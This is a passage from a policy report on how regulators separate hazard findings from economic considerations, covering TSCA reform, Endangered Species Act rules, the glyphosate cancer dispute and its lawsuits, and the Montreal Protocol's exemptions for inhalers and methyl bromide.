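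The other is section 21(b)(4)(B)(ii), on citizens' petitions. If EPA rejects a petition to regulate a chemical, the petitioners can ask a judge to decide whether the risk is unreasonable, and the judge must ignore cost. In 2024 a federal judge in California used this procedure to order EPA to act on fluoride in drinking water. Under the draft, the judge would no longer have to ignore cost. People could also no longer petition for a new restriction on an existing chemical. They could only ask EPA to consider the chemical for priority review, or to change or repeal an existing restriction.

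The draft does not change section 6(b)(4)(A), which excludes cost from the main risk evaluation. EPA would still have to evaluate the risk of asbestos or tervane without considering the cost of a ban. "Unreasonable risk" could then have different meanings in an ordinary evaluation and in an urgent finding under section 4(f), which would give ample grounds for legal disputes.

The draft's change to section 6(a) could matter more than either deletion. Current law requires EPA to restrict a chemical enough that it no longer presents an unreasonable risk. The draft would require EPA only to minimise the risk "to the extent reasonably feasible". If tervane in water mains presented an unreasonable risk, current law would let EPA consider the $3 billion cost of relining when it set the deadline, and grant the use a time-limited exemption if it qualified. Under the draft, EPA might be able to leave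 most of the lining in place indefinitely because replacing it was not reasonably feasible.

Other government departments would also gain a formal role in the risk evaluation. EPA would have to let them submit information on critical uses, alternatives and supply chains, and give them at least 30 days to comment on the draft evaluation before the public saw it. EPA still could not consider any of this when judging the risk. The information would be useful later, but the arrangement has the same drawback as involving industry earlier in the Stockholm reviews. Here, a department that wants to keep a chemical could also argue for it in private.

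The draft would also narrow the risk evaluation without mentioning economics. EPA could consider only hazards and exposures that were "more likely than not" to result in an unreasonable risk. This is awkward because EPA would have to predict an evaluation's result to decide what to include in it.

### Protection after a species is listed

The Endangered Species Act has a clearer division because it makes listing a species and protecting its habitat separate decisions. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service decide whether a species is in danger. Once they list it, they normally designate critical habitat, the areas essential to its conservation. Federal agencies must then avoid funding, permitting or carrying out anything likely to destroy those areas. When designating habitat, the two services must consider the effects on the economy and national security.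 They may leave out an area if the benefits of doing so outweigh the benefits of including it, unless the species would go extinct as a result.

A committee of senior officials can also exempt a project from some of the law's requirements. On 31 March 2026 it granted its first exemption in more than three decades, voting unanimously to exempt oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico and citing national security and energy needs, according to Reuters' *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections* (2026).

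Two rules that took effect on 20 August 2026 give economics more weight after a species is listed, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). Both rules apply only to the Fish and Wildlife Service and only to future decisions.

The habitat rule requires the agency to exclude an area when the benefits of exclusion outweigh those of designation, unless exclusion would cause the species to become extinct. The statute makes such exclusions optional. Anyone with credible information about a meaningful economic effect can trigger the comparison. The agency must also publish a draft economic analysis with each proposal.

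Species listed as "threatened", meaning likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future, used to receive most of the protections for endangered species automatically, including the ban on killing or capturing them. Under the new regulation, the agency must write a separate rule for each newly listed threatened species and consider both conservation and economic effects when it decides which protections are "necessary and advisable". The agency intends to issue each rule together with the listing, but the regulation sets no deadline.

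The listing decision must still exclude cost, but listing now has less effect by itself. Federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising the species, but the prohibitions on landowners and companies do not apply until the second decision. In this respect the threatened list now more closely resembles the EU's list of substances of very high concern, except that a declining species may not survive a long delay between the two decisions.

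In *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform*, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service says the changes fit protections to each species and relieve people of the burdens of uniform rules. In *Trump Administration Attempts to Further Weaken Endangered Species Act*, the campaign group Earthjustice objects that the rules put "economic interests" ahead of critical habitat. Twenty states and Washington, D.C., sued in September over these and other changes, including a July rule under which destroying a protected animal's habitat no longer counts as harming the animal.

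### Whether to publish the cost of a listing

The Services' regulation requires them to make listing decisions on the scientific and commercial evidence "without reference to possible economic or other impacts of such determination". In November 2025 they proposed deleting that phrase (Federal Register 2025). The first Trump administration had removed it in 2019, and the Biden administration had restored it in 2024. Several states and environmental groups challenged the 2019 version in court, but the judge sent it back to the Services without ruling on whether it was lawful.

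The deletion does not appear to be final. Reuters' timeline, which runs to 21 September 2026, includes the two July rules but no final rule making the deletion. NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Proposed Rules to Revise Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2025) lists it as a proposal.

The Services say they want to match the statute, which requires them to rely "solely" on the best data and does not contain the extra phrase. In 2019 they argued that cost figures could inform the public without influencing the decision. *Trump admin revives idea of allowing FYI cost studies in ESA listings* (Doyle, 2025) quotes Timothy Male of the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, who supports publication because he thinks the public should sometimes know the good and bad economic effects of a listing and that "we shouldn't pretend it is cost, or benefit, free."

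Critics fear that the proposal will harm vulnerable species. Opponents of the 2019 version argued that it would bring economics into a decision that Congress had reserved for science. Officials who have just commissioned a study of what a listing will cost will find it hard to ignore the result when the biological evidence is close. The Department of the Interior's *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty* lends the critics some support, because it describes the proposal as "allowing transparent consideration of economic impacts", which the statute forbids at the listing stage.

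Air quality standards offer some evidence that publishing cost estimates does not make the health test meaningless. EPA has long published estimates of what its standards will cost, while stating that it did not use them to set the level. Scalia wrote in *Whitman* that proof of secret reliance on cost would be a reason to strike down a standard. Such proof is hard to find, but EPA has adopted expensive standards despite its own estimates.

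Cost can still affect when a decision happens. In 2011 EPA was preparing a stricter ozone standard that it expected to cost between $19 billion and $90 billion a year. President Obama asked it to withdraw the draft, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered and noting that another review was already under way. *Whitman* forbids EPA to set a standard on economic grounds, but EPA set no new standard that year. The estimate was probably not the only reason for the withdrawal, since industry would have complained about the cost anyway, but an official figure made the complaint harder to dismiss.

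A species listing could stall in the same way, and the Services already have a backlog of species awaiting decisions. They could address Male's point by publishing the cost study after the listing, along with the economic analysis they must prepare for critical habitat. The public would still learn what the listing cost and would lose only the chance to comment on cost before the decision, when the law requires the Services to ignore such comments.

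## The dispute over the cancer classification of glyphosate

Most American laws that bar officials from considering cost in the first decision let them consider it in a later one. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) makes hazard findings and leaves any later decision to others. In 2015 it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Regulators in Europe and the United States disagreed, and the finding had large legal effects in the United States without any official comparison of the product's danger with its value.

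Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, which Monsanto introduced in 1974. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) estimates that American farms used about 127,000 tonnes of glyphosate a year between 2012 and 2018.

### What IARC classifies

IARC rates the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer. Slides by Guyton (2017), an IARC scientist, set out its two steps:

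1. A working group of outside scientists rates the human studies and the animal studies separately, for example as "sufficient", "limited" or "inadequate" evidence of cancer. It rates the evidence on mechanism, meaning how the agent might cause cancer, as weak, moderate or strong.
2. The group combines these ratings and places the agent in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), Group 2A (probably carcinogenic), Group 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or Group 3 (not classifiable).

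IARC groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. Tobacco smoke and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence is strong for both. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18 percent, which would increase a lifetime risk of 5 percent to 5.9 percent. When IARC classified processed meat in 2015, the WHO cited estimates that diets high in it caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million for tobacco.

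In IARC's scheme, "probably" marks a level of evidence below Group 1 and has no numerical meaning. *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), the IARC volume that contains the glyphosate assessment, explains that the agency identifies hazards even when the risk at current exposures is very low, because new uses could raise exposure.

### The 2015 finding

Seventeen experts from 11 countries assessed glyphosate and four other pesticides in March 2015, according to their published summary, *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate* (2015). IARC's *Q&A on Glyphosate* gives the ratings:

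- Human evidence was "limited". Some studies of people who used glyphosate products linked them to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system.
- Animal evidence was "sufficient". It came from studies of pure glyphosate, mainly on kidney and blood-vessel tumours in male mice.
- Evidence that glyphosate damages DNA was "strong", both for the pure chemical and for the products.

Under IARC's rules at the time, limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence together put an agent in Group 2A. If the experts had rated the animal evidence as limited too, glyphosate would normally have gone into Group 2B. The classification therefore depended heavily on how they interpreted a few studies of mice.

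### Different questions or different answers

| Body | Year | What it assessed | Conclusion on cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | 2015 | Hazard | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | 2015 | Hazard and risk | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans |
| Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues | 2016 | Risk from residues in food | Unlikely to pose a risk through the diet |
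| EPA | 2017 | Hazard and risk | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans |
| RAC, the EU's Committee for Risk Assessment | 2017 and 2022 | Hazard | Does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen |

A common explanation for the disagreement is that IARC asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer, while the others asked whether it does so at the levels people are actually exposed to. This fits the joint meeting of experts for the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which had to assess only traces of pesticide in food. The meeting could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it considered such doses irrelevant to the diet, which is compatible with IARC's finding.

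The explanation does not fit RAC, which classified the hazard, as IARC had. EU law uses IARC's definitions of "sufficient" and "limited" evidence for this purpose. RAC concluded that none of the available categories (known, presumed or suspected human carcinogen) applied to glyphosate, and ECHA (2022) defended that conclusion against a report by a health campaign group. EFSA's 2015 conclusion was also about hazard. EPA's phrase "not likely to be carcinogenic" is also one of its hazard categories, although EPA then assesses risk too.

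Exposure did affect RAC's view of the hazard in one respect. RAC accepted that male mice given very large doses of glyphosate developed a rare kidney tumour more often, but thought this had little relevance to people because the doses were so high. Toxicologists have good reason to discount such results, since an enormous dose can injure an animal in ways that a small one would not. Two bodies can therefore both say they are assessing hazard but disagree about how much the dose should matter.

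RAC's finding also had greater legal consequences than IARC's. With narrow exceptions, EU law forbids approving a pesticide ingredient that is a known or presumed human carcinogen, whereas an IARC classification does not by itself ban anything. Companies and campaigners therefore had more reason to press RAC, though this does not show that RAC's members gave in. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023, after EFSA had found no critical concerns.

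### Company studies and commercial products

The bodies did not all use the same evidence. IARC accepts only publicly available data, so that anyone can check its reasoning. Regulators and the FAO/WHO meeting also read unpublished studies that manufacturers submitted. In a 2019 passage quoted on Bayer's website, EPA argued that including such studies made its own review more robust.

Company studies usually follow official test guidelines and give regulators data on every animal, but the company has a financial interest in the result and outsiders often cannot see the data. Outsiders can examine and criticize published research, but journals are more likely to print studies that find an effect. David Eastmond, a toxicologist who served on the FAO/WHO panel, said the larger collection of studies gave clearly negative results for DNA damage when animals swallowed glyphosate (FactCheck.org,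 *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut*, 2026).

IARC's rule also excluded some academic work. Aaron Blair, who chaired the 2015 meeting, was an investigator on a large American study of farm workers. Reuters reported in 2017 that he had known of newer results from that study showing no link between glyphosate and lymphoma. The results had not been published, so the working group could not use them.

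Besides glyphosate, the products that people spray contain surfactants, which help the liquid stick to leaves and soak in. According to the *Toxicological Profile for Glyphosate* from ATSDR, a US federal health agency, surfactants may cause part of the products' toxicity, so tests of pure glyphosate may not show what happens to people who use the products. RAC classified glyphosate itself, whereas IARC's human evidence came from studies of people who had used the products, which cannot show which ingredient caused any harm. But IARC's animal evidence came from pure glyphosate, so surfactants cannot explain why RAC read the mouse studies differently.

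### How to count tumours in mice

The disagreement over kidney tumours goes back to a Monsanto study from 1983 with about 50 male mice in each of four groups. After a second examination of the tissue, the count was one tumour in the untreated group, none at the low dose, one at the middle dose and three at the high dose. The high dose was about 4,800 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, equivalent to a 75-kilogram person swallowing about 360 grams of glyphosate daily.

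The usual version of the statistical test for whether tumours increase with the dose gives a 3.4 percent probability of a trend at least this strong if glyphosate has no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if that probability is below 5 percent. The exact version of the test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives 6.5 percent. IARC counted the trend as evidence, partly because these tumours are so rare in mice, while EPA found no significant increase. A difference of one tumour would have changed the results that both agencies were assessing.

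Companies and other researchers have run at least 21 long-term studies of glyphosate, 13 in rats and 8 in mice. If each study compared 20 types of tumour, there would be 420 comparisons, and about 21 would show a significant increase by chance even if glyphosate were harmless. Critics also say that IARC did not allow enough for such chance results. Its defenders answer that kidney tumours and lymphomas appear in male mice in several studies, and that regulators who explain away each result separately could miss a real pattern.

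Both concerns are reasonable, and how to balance them depends partly on whether a false alarm or a missed carcinogen would be worse. IARC and the regulators made different choices on this question of risk assessment policy, and neither had to consider glyphosate's value to farmers.

### Studies of people who use glyphosate

Case-control studies raised the first concerns. In these studies, researchers ask people who have a cancer and similar people who do not about their past. A Swedish study published in 2008 compared 910 people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma and 1,016 without it. Glyphosate users had about twice the odds of the disease. However, only 29 of the patients and 18 of the others had used glyphosate. When the researchers adjusted for other pesticides, the increase fell to about 50 percent, which could easily have been chance. Patients may also try harder than healthy people to remember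 what they sprayed.

The Agricultural Health Study avoids that problem by tracking people before they become ill. It enrolled licensed pesticide users, mostly farmers, in Iowa and North Carolina in the 1990s. An analysis published in 2018 covered more than 54,000 of them, about 83 percent of whom had used glyphosate. Non-Hodgkin lymphoma was 13 percent less common among the quarter of users with the highest exposure than among people who had never used glyphosate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate of acute myeloid leukaemia was 2.4 times as high in the most exposed group as in people who had never used it, but there were too few cases to rule out chance. The study's main weakness is its information on exposure. More than a third of participants did not complete a follow-up questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their later use.

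A 2019 analysis pooled this study with French and Norwegian ones, covering more than 300,000 farmers and farm workers. It found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole, but a 36 percent higher rate of its most common type, a result on the border of statistical significance.

The same year, Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the 2018 Agricultural Health Study results with those of five case-control studies, using the most heavily exposed people from each where possible, and found a 41 percent higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. EPA questioned the focus on those groups. Zhang told FactCheck.org that it was common sense, because a carcinogen should do most harm where exposure is highest. That is a fair reason, but the Agricultural Health Study found no increase in its most exposed group, so the overall increase comes from the older case-control studies, which have a weaker design. Zhang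 has been an expert witness for people suing over Roundup.

Taken together, the human studies make a large increase in lymphoma among farmers unlikely but cannot exclude a small one. They provide no evidence that traces in food cause cancer.

### Evidence since the classifications

In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy published a rat study, *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate*. Researchers gave rats glyphosate or one of two commercial products, starting before birth. The lowest of the three doses matched the EU's acceptable daily intake for people, per kilogram of body weight, and the highest was 100 times that. The researchers reported more tumours of several kinds, including leukaemia early in life, which is rare in these rats. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment replied that the unusual design made comparison difficult and that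 earlier studies with much higher doses had not found the same effects. Alan Boobis, who led the FAO/WHO panel, objected that the institute had been reluctant to let outsiders examine its raw data, a complaint critics have often made about industry's studies.

In December 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a well-known 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which had found that Roundup posed no health risk to people. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the editor, Martin van den Berg, doubted that the review's authors were independent. In his notice, quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, he objected that the review based its conclusions "solely on unpublished studies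 from Monsanto" and ignored other long-term studies. Monsanto employees had apparently written parts of it without being named as authors. Bayer says the acknowledgements properly disclosed Monsanto's role. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues want the journal to reverse its decision.

The retraction is a good reason to distrust industry summaries of the evidence. It affects the regulators' case less, because they examined many of the original studies themselves and later had the 2018 results on farm workers.

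NIEHS released three reviews of existing research in November 2026, at the request of the US health department. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reports that one review found a "positive association" between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. According to that review, "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out", because the studies differed on which types of lymphoma were involved. In its overview, NIEHS concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen".

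Both sides claimed support from these reviews. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) presents them as matching IARC's finding. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, considers them consistent with the regulators' view. NIEHS had planned to rate the level of evidence but dropped that step when it decided to write the work up as journal articles, so readers could choose whichever sentence supported their position.

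EPA's position is unsettled. In its 2017 review, the agency said the data did not allow a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, yet it classified glyphosate as "not likely to be carcinogenic". A federal appeals court threw out the agency's health finding in 2022, partly because EPA had not followed its own cancer guidelines. *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reports that EPA expects to finish a new risk assessment early in 2027. The agency faces political pressure from both sides. In February 2026 President Trump ordered support for glyphosate production on national security grounds, while the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., once worked with lawyers suing over Roundup.

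### California's cancer warning

Under Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, a hazard finding can lead directly to a legal listing. The state must list chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer", including those for which IARC finds sufficient evidence in people or animals. The state added glyphosate in July 2017 without reviewing the science again, and the law did not allow it to consider what farmers would lose or what they might use instead.

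A listing obliges most businesses to warn people before exposing them to the chemical, unless lifetime exposure at the level involved would cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people. The state set this threshold for glyphosate at 1,100 micrograms a day. The duty to warn therefore depends on exposure, but neither the listing nor the duty depends on the chemical's economic value or the alternatives to it.

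Farm groups and Monsanto sued to stop California from requiring a cancer warning for glyphosate. A federal judge blocked the warning in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the state could not force companies to print it. The usual text would have said that glyphosate was known to cause cancer, when most regulators thought otherwise. California had offered a longer warning that cited IARC's classification, reported EPA's contrary view and explained that the risk depends on exposure. The court rejected that too, because the overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe. Glyphosate remains on California's list of carcinogens, but sellers do not have to give the warning.

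### The Roundup lawsuits and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

IARC's finding also prompted thousands of lawsuits by people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In the first trial, in 2018, a California jury awarded a school groundskeeper $289 million, which the courts later cut to about $20.5 million. Jurors in these cases had to decide whether Roundup had caused one person's cancer, which they could not determine from a hazard classification.

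The lawsuits changed the market without any comparison of costs and benefits. From 2023, Bayer replaced glyphosate in its American garden products "exclusively to manage litigation risk", according to a company statement quoted in *Bayer won its Roundup case* (Savage, 2026). Some of the new products contain diquat, a weedkiller that the EU decided in 2018 to stop approving because of risks to birds and to people near treated fields. No public body had to ask whether the substitutes were safer. Bayer also considered withdrawing glyphosate from American farms, where the loss would have been much greater.

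One of the lawsuits reached the Supreme Court. John Durnell, from Missouri, developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup for about 20 years, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court overturned that result in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026, by 7 votes to 2. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, sets out Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reasoning:

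1. The federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones.
2. A state court judgment that a company should have printed a warning counts as a labelling requirement.
3. EPA approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and the company must use the approved label.
4. Durnell's claim would require a different label, so federal law overrides it.

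Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that federal law also prohibits selling a pesticide without adequate warnings, even when the EPA has approved the label. In her view, Missouri was enforcing the same duty, so its law imposed no additional requirement.

The Court ruled on pre-emption, meaning whether federal law displaces state law. It did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the Missouri judge who approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion on 20 November did not decide that either. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer.

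The ruling leaves the question of cancer warnings on pesticide labels to EPA, under a law that combines hazard assessment with socioeconomic evaluation. A label must protect people against "unreasonable" risk, and Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026) notes that the law's definition of this term takes economic and social costs and benefits into account. EPA has defended the lack of a cancer warning for glyphosate on scientific grounds, but the law would let it consider a pesticide's usefulness when deciding what to tell users about the danger.

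### How to word a hazard finding

"Probably carcinogenic" is a poor phrase for a listing body to copy, because most readers will take it as a statement about their own chance of getting cancer. A clearer finding would name the evidence and its limits. For IARC's assessment of glyphosate, it might have read:

Studies of farm workers give limited evidence that products containing glyphosate cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Pure glyphosate caused tumours in mice that received at least 1 gram per kilogram of body weight a day. The committee used only publicly available studies and did not estimate the risk from food or from normal use.

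This wording separates the products from the pure chemical and gives the dose, so readers can see how far the mice's exposure was from ordinary exposure. Experts who disagree can also see where to look. A listing body that departs from an earlier assessment should explain whether it used different data, a different statistical test or a different standard of proof. Otherwise people will assume, as many did with glyphosate, that the bodies were simply answering different questions.

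The finding still needs a formal category. NIEHS's reviews had many qualifications but no rating, and did little to settle the argument. A treaty in particular needs a definite yes or no on whether a proposal goes forward. The category could describe the evidence, for example "sufficient evidence of hazard to proceed", which is harder to mistake for a prediction about people's health.

Careful wording does not change the effect a finding has under other laws. California would have listed glyphosate under Proposition 65 however well IARC had explained its finding, because the listing depends on the rating of the animal evidence. Negotiators can at least decide what a finding triggers under their own treaty. If a positive finding only sends a proposal to the next stage, as under the Stockholm Convention, experts can report weak or disputed evidence of a hazard without also deciding what happens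 to the product.

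## Alternatives and essential uses in the ozone treaty

Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments have spent much of their time considering alternatives to harmful chemicals, which the experts who classified glyphosate did not have to do. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges, spray cans and foam, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments accepted this within a few years of the first agreement. Since then they have argued mostly about what could replace each chemical, how soon, and who would pay.

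Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, countries limit how much of each listed chemical they produce and consume, and for most chemicals the limit eventually falls to zero. The preamble calls for controls based on scientific knowledge, "taking into account technical and economic considerations".

### Science and technology panels

Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years. Three panels of experts advise them, as the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* explains:

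- The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer and related changes in the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to health and nature.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies substitutes, their cost and availability, and requests for exemptions.

The same members of the Stockholm committee assess hazard and economics one after the other, whereas the ozone panels have different members and work at the same time. No rule requires TEAP to wait for a finding of harm. Economics had its own panel in 1989, but the parties merged it with the technology panel a year later. The merger made sense because the cost of giving up a chemical depends on what would replace it.

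TEAP has about 20 members and five specialist committees. Governments nominate the members, who serve as individuals and cannot be current government representatives. Members may work for a company with an interest in the subject if they disclose that interest, though a conflict of interest can exclude them from a discussion. An engineer at a refrigerator manufacturer probably knows better than most academics whether a new coolant works, but may also gain from a particular answer. Unlike the Stockholm committee, TEAP does not admit observers to its meetings, so outsiders cannot see how it handles such conflicts. Its terms of reference forbid it to recommend policy, but it advises on whether a requested exemption meets the parties' criteria.

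### Adding a chemical and tightening its limits

Parties add a chemical to the list by amending the Protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Once a chemical is listed, parties can change its limits and deadlines through a faster process called an adjustment. An adjustment binds all parties to the listing six months after formal notice, and none can opt out, even if they voted against it.

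If consensus fails, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The original 1987 rule, which the parties replaced in 1990, instead required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which would have let a few heavy users block a change. The parties had not needed either rule by July 2026, when the Ozone Secretariat recorded a warning that a contested committee seat might force the first vote in the Protocol's 40-year history.

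Because they could adjust the schedule later, the parties were able to list CFCs before they knew how to replace them all. The 1987 agreement called only for halving consumption by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end consumption in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Scientific findings contributed to this acceleration. Researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and soon traced it to CFCs and similar chemicals. But the findings do not explain why some uses ended much earlier than others, since a CFC does the same damage whether it comes from hairspray or an asthma inhaler. Developed countries ended new production for hairspray by 1996, while inhalers kept their exemption for another two decades because patients needed them and had no adequate replacement.

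Substitutes also seem to have influenced the treatment of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), though less clearly. HCFCs deplete ozone too, but companies used them to replace CFCs. The parties gave developed countries until 2020 to phase them out, with a small allowance until 2030 for servicing old equipment and a few other uses. Part of the extra time reflects the fact that HCFCs do much less damage per kilogram than CFCs.

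### The essential-use test

Governments agreed in 1992 on a test for uses that could continue after the phase-out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* gives it two parts, both of which a use must satisfy:

1. The use is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual aspects.
2. No technically and economically feasible alternative is available that is acceptable for the environment and health.

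Even when a use qualifies as essential, the parties should allow new production only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to limit the use and its emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need. A government nominates the use, TEAP reviews the request, and the parties decide. TEAP also considers whether uses that qualified earlier still do.

The size of the harm from a particular use matters little in this test. If tervane, the imaginary solvent, were subject to it, the household spray would fail because people could clean with a substitute at modest cost. The sealed degreasing machines would probably fail too, despite their tiny risk, because degreasing is hardly critical to society and a substitute exists. The water mains would meet the first condition because drinking water is necessary for health. The outcome would then depend on whether paying an extra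 $3 billion a year was "economically feasible", for which the decision sets no threshold.

This defect matters less for ozone-depleting substances than it would for a toxic solvent. A kilogram of escaped CFC does the same damage wherever it was used, so governments have less need to compare exposures from different uses.

### Asthma inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler uses a pressurised gas to push a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. In the 1990s the gas was usually a CFC. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998) put world use at about 10,000 tonnes a year for some 500 million inhalers, or roughly 20 grams each.

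Inhalers easily satisfied the first part of the test, so their exemption depended on the second. Dry-powder inhalers need no propellant, but some patients cannot breathe in hard enough to use them. Companies therefore had to reformulate their drugs with new propellants, test each product and get it approved.

The parties exempted 13,870 tonnes of CFCs for all essential uses in 1996 and 258 tonnes in 2015, the last year of the exemptions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. Most of the exempted CFCs went into inhalers. The total rose from 682 tonnes in 2009 to 2,488 in 2010, when the phase-out date for developing countries arrived and their inhaler makers began to need exemptions. National figures could fall quickly once substitutes reached the market. The American allowance for inhalers dropped from 1,002 tonnes in 2006 to 167 in 2007, according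 to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2006) and its successor for 2007.

A substitute can be economically feasible for a country and still cost some patients much more. VATIS Update's *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016) describes CFC replacements as affordable and available worldwide. In the United States, however, the new CFC-free inhalers were patented, while the old ones had cheap generic versions. Privately insured patients paid about $14 for an albuterol inhaler in 2004 and $25 just after the CFC versions left the market at the end of 2008.

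### Methyl bromide and market disruption

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Growers injected it into the soil before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Developed countries had to end most uses by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

Growing strawberries with methyl bromide would have had trouble qualifying as critical for the functioning of society. In 1997 the parties wrote a different test for methyl bromide alone, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use is "critical" if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible and acceptable alternative suited to the crop and the local circumstances.

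The government that requests the exemption judges whether the market disruption would be significant. The decision directs TEAP to review alternatives, stocks, efforts to reduce emissions and the search for substitutes, but does not list market disruption. The parties can still refuse a request, but they have no independent assessment of the economic claim behind it.

The United States made by far the largest requests. For 2005 it asked for about 39 percent of its 1991 use, although the Protocol had already limited developed countries to 30 percent in 2003 and 2004. An exemption that large could have let American use rise in the year it was supposed to end. The European Union and others objected, and after the parties failed to agree in late 2003, they held a special meeting in March 2004. They settled on 35 percent, with new production limited to 30 percent and the rest coming from stocks.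 A supplement of about 611 tonnes, which EPA (2005) later allocated, brought the total to just over 37 percent.

| Year | CFCs exempted, all countries (tonnes) | Methyl bromide exempted, United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | No exemption needed yet |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 9,553 |
| 2007 | 1,928 | 6,749 |
| 2009 | 682 | 4,262 |
| 2011 | 1,263 | 2,055 |
| 2013 | 696 | 562 |
| 2015 | 258 | 377 |
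| 2016 | 0 | 235 |

American growers argued that substitutes for methyl bromide worked less well in some soils and climates, that local safety rules restricted one of the main substitutes, and that competitors in Mexico could keep using methyl bromide for another ten years. Critics replied that farmers elsewhere already managed without it, that American companies held large stocks, and that the requests protected market share. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the 2005 allocation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that American courts could not enforce the decisions of the Protocol's parties.

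The growers' point about Mexico describes a real cost, but the treaty's timetable causes that cost whether or not an alternative works. The argument is relevant under a test based on market disruption, but it would have been much harder to use under the 1992 test.

Even so, the exemptions did not become permanent. The American total fell by 96 percent in ten years, and CFC exemptions fell by 85 percent in the ten years after 1996. The looser test caused harm mainly at the start, when it exempted more than a third of former American use, whereas CFC exemptions began at little more than 1 percent of the roughly one million tonnes the world used each year in the mid-1980s.

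Canada received the last critical-use exemption for methyl bromide, 2.85 tonnes for young strawberry plants in 2025, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. Countries still used about 8,000 tonnes in 2024 to fumigate goods in quarantine or before shipment, because the Protocol exempts these uses without applying any test. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) accepts that many countries may need methyl bromide for specific quarantine pests in the long term. For treatment before shipment, it finds several alternatives that are at least as effective and safer. Governments have not had to justify these 8,000 tonnes, whereas the critical-use test, despite its faults, made them defend their requests every year.

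### The phase-down of HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs and HCFCs, do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, when HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, the parties agreed to control HFCs in the Kigali Amendment.

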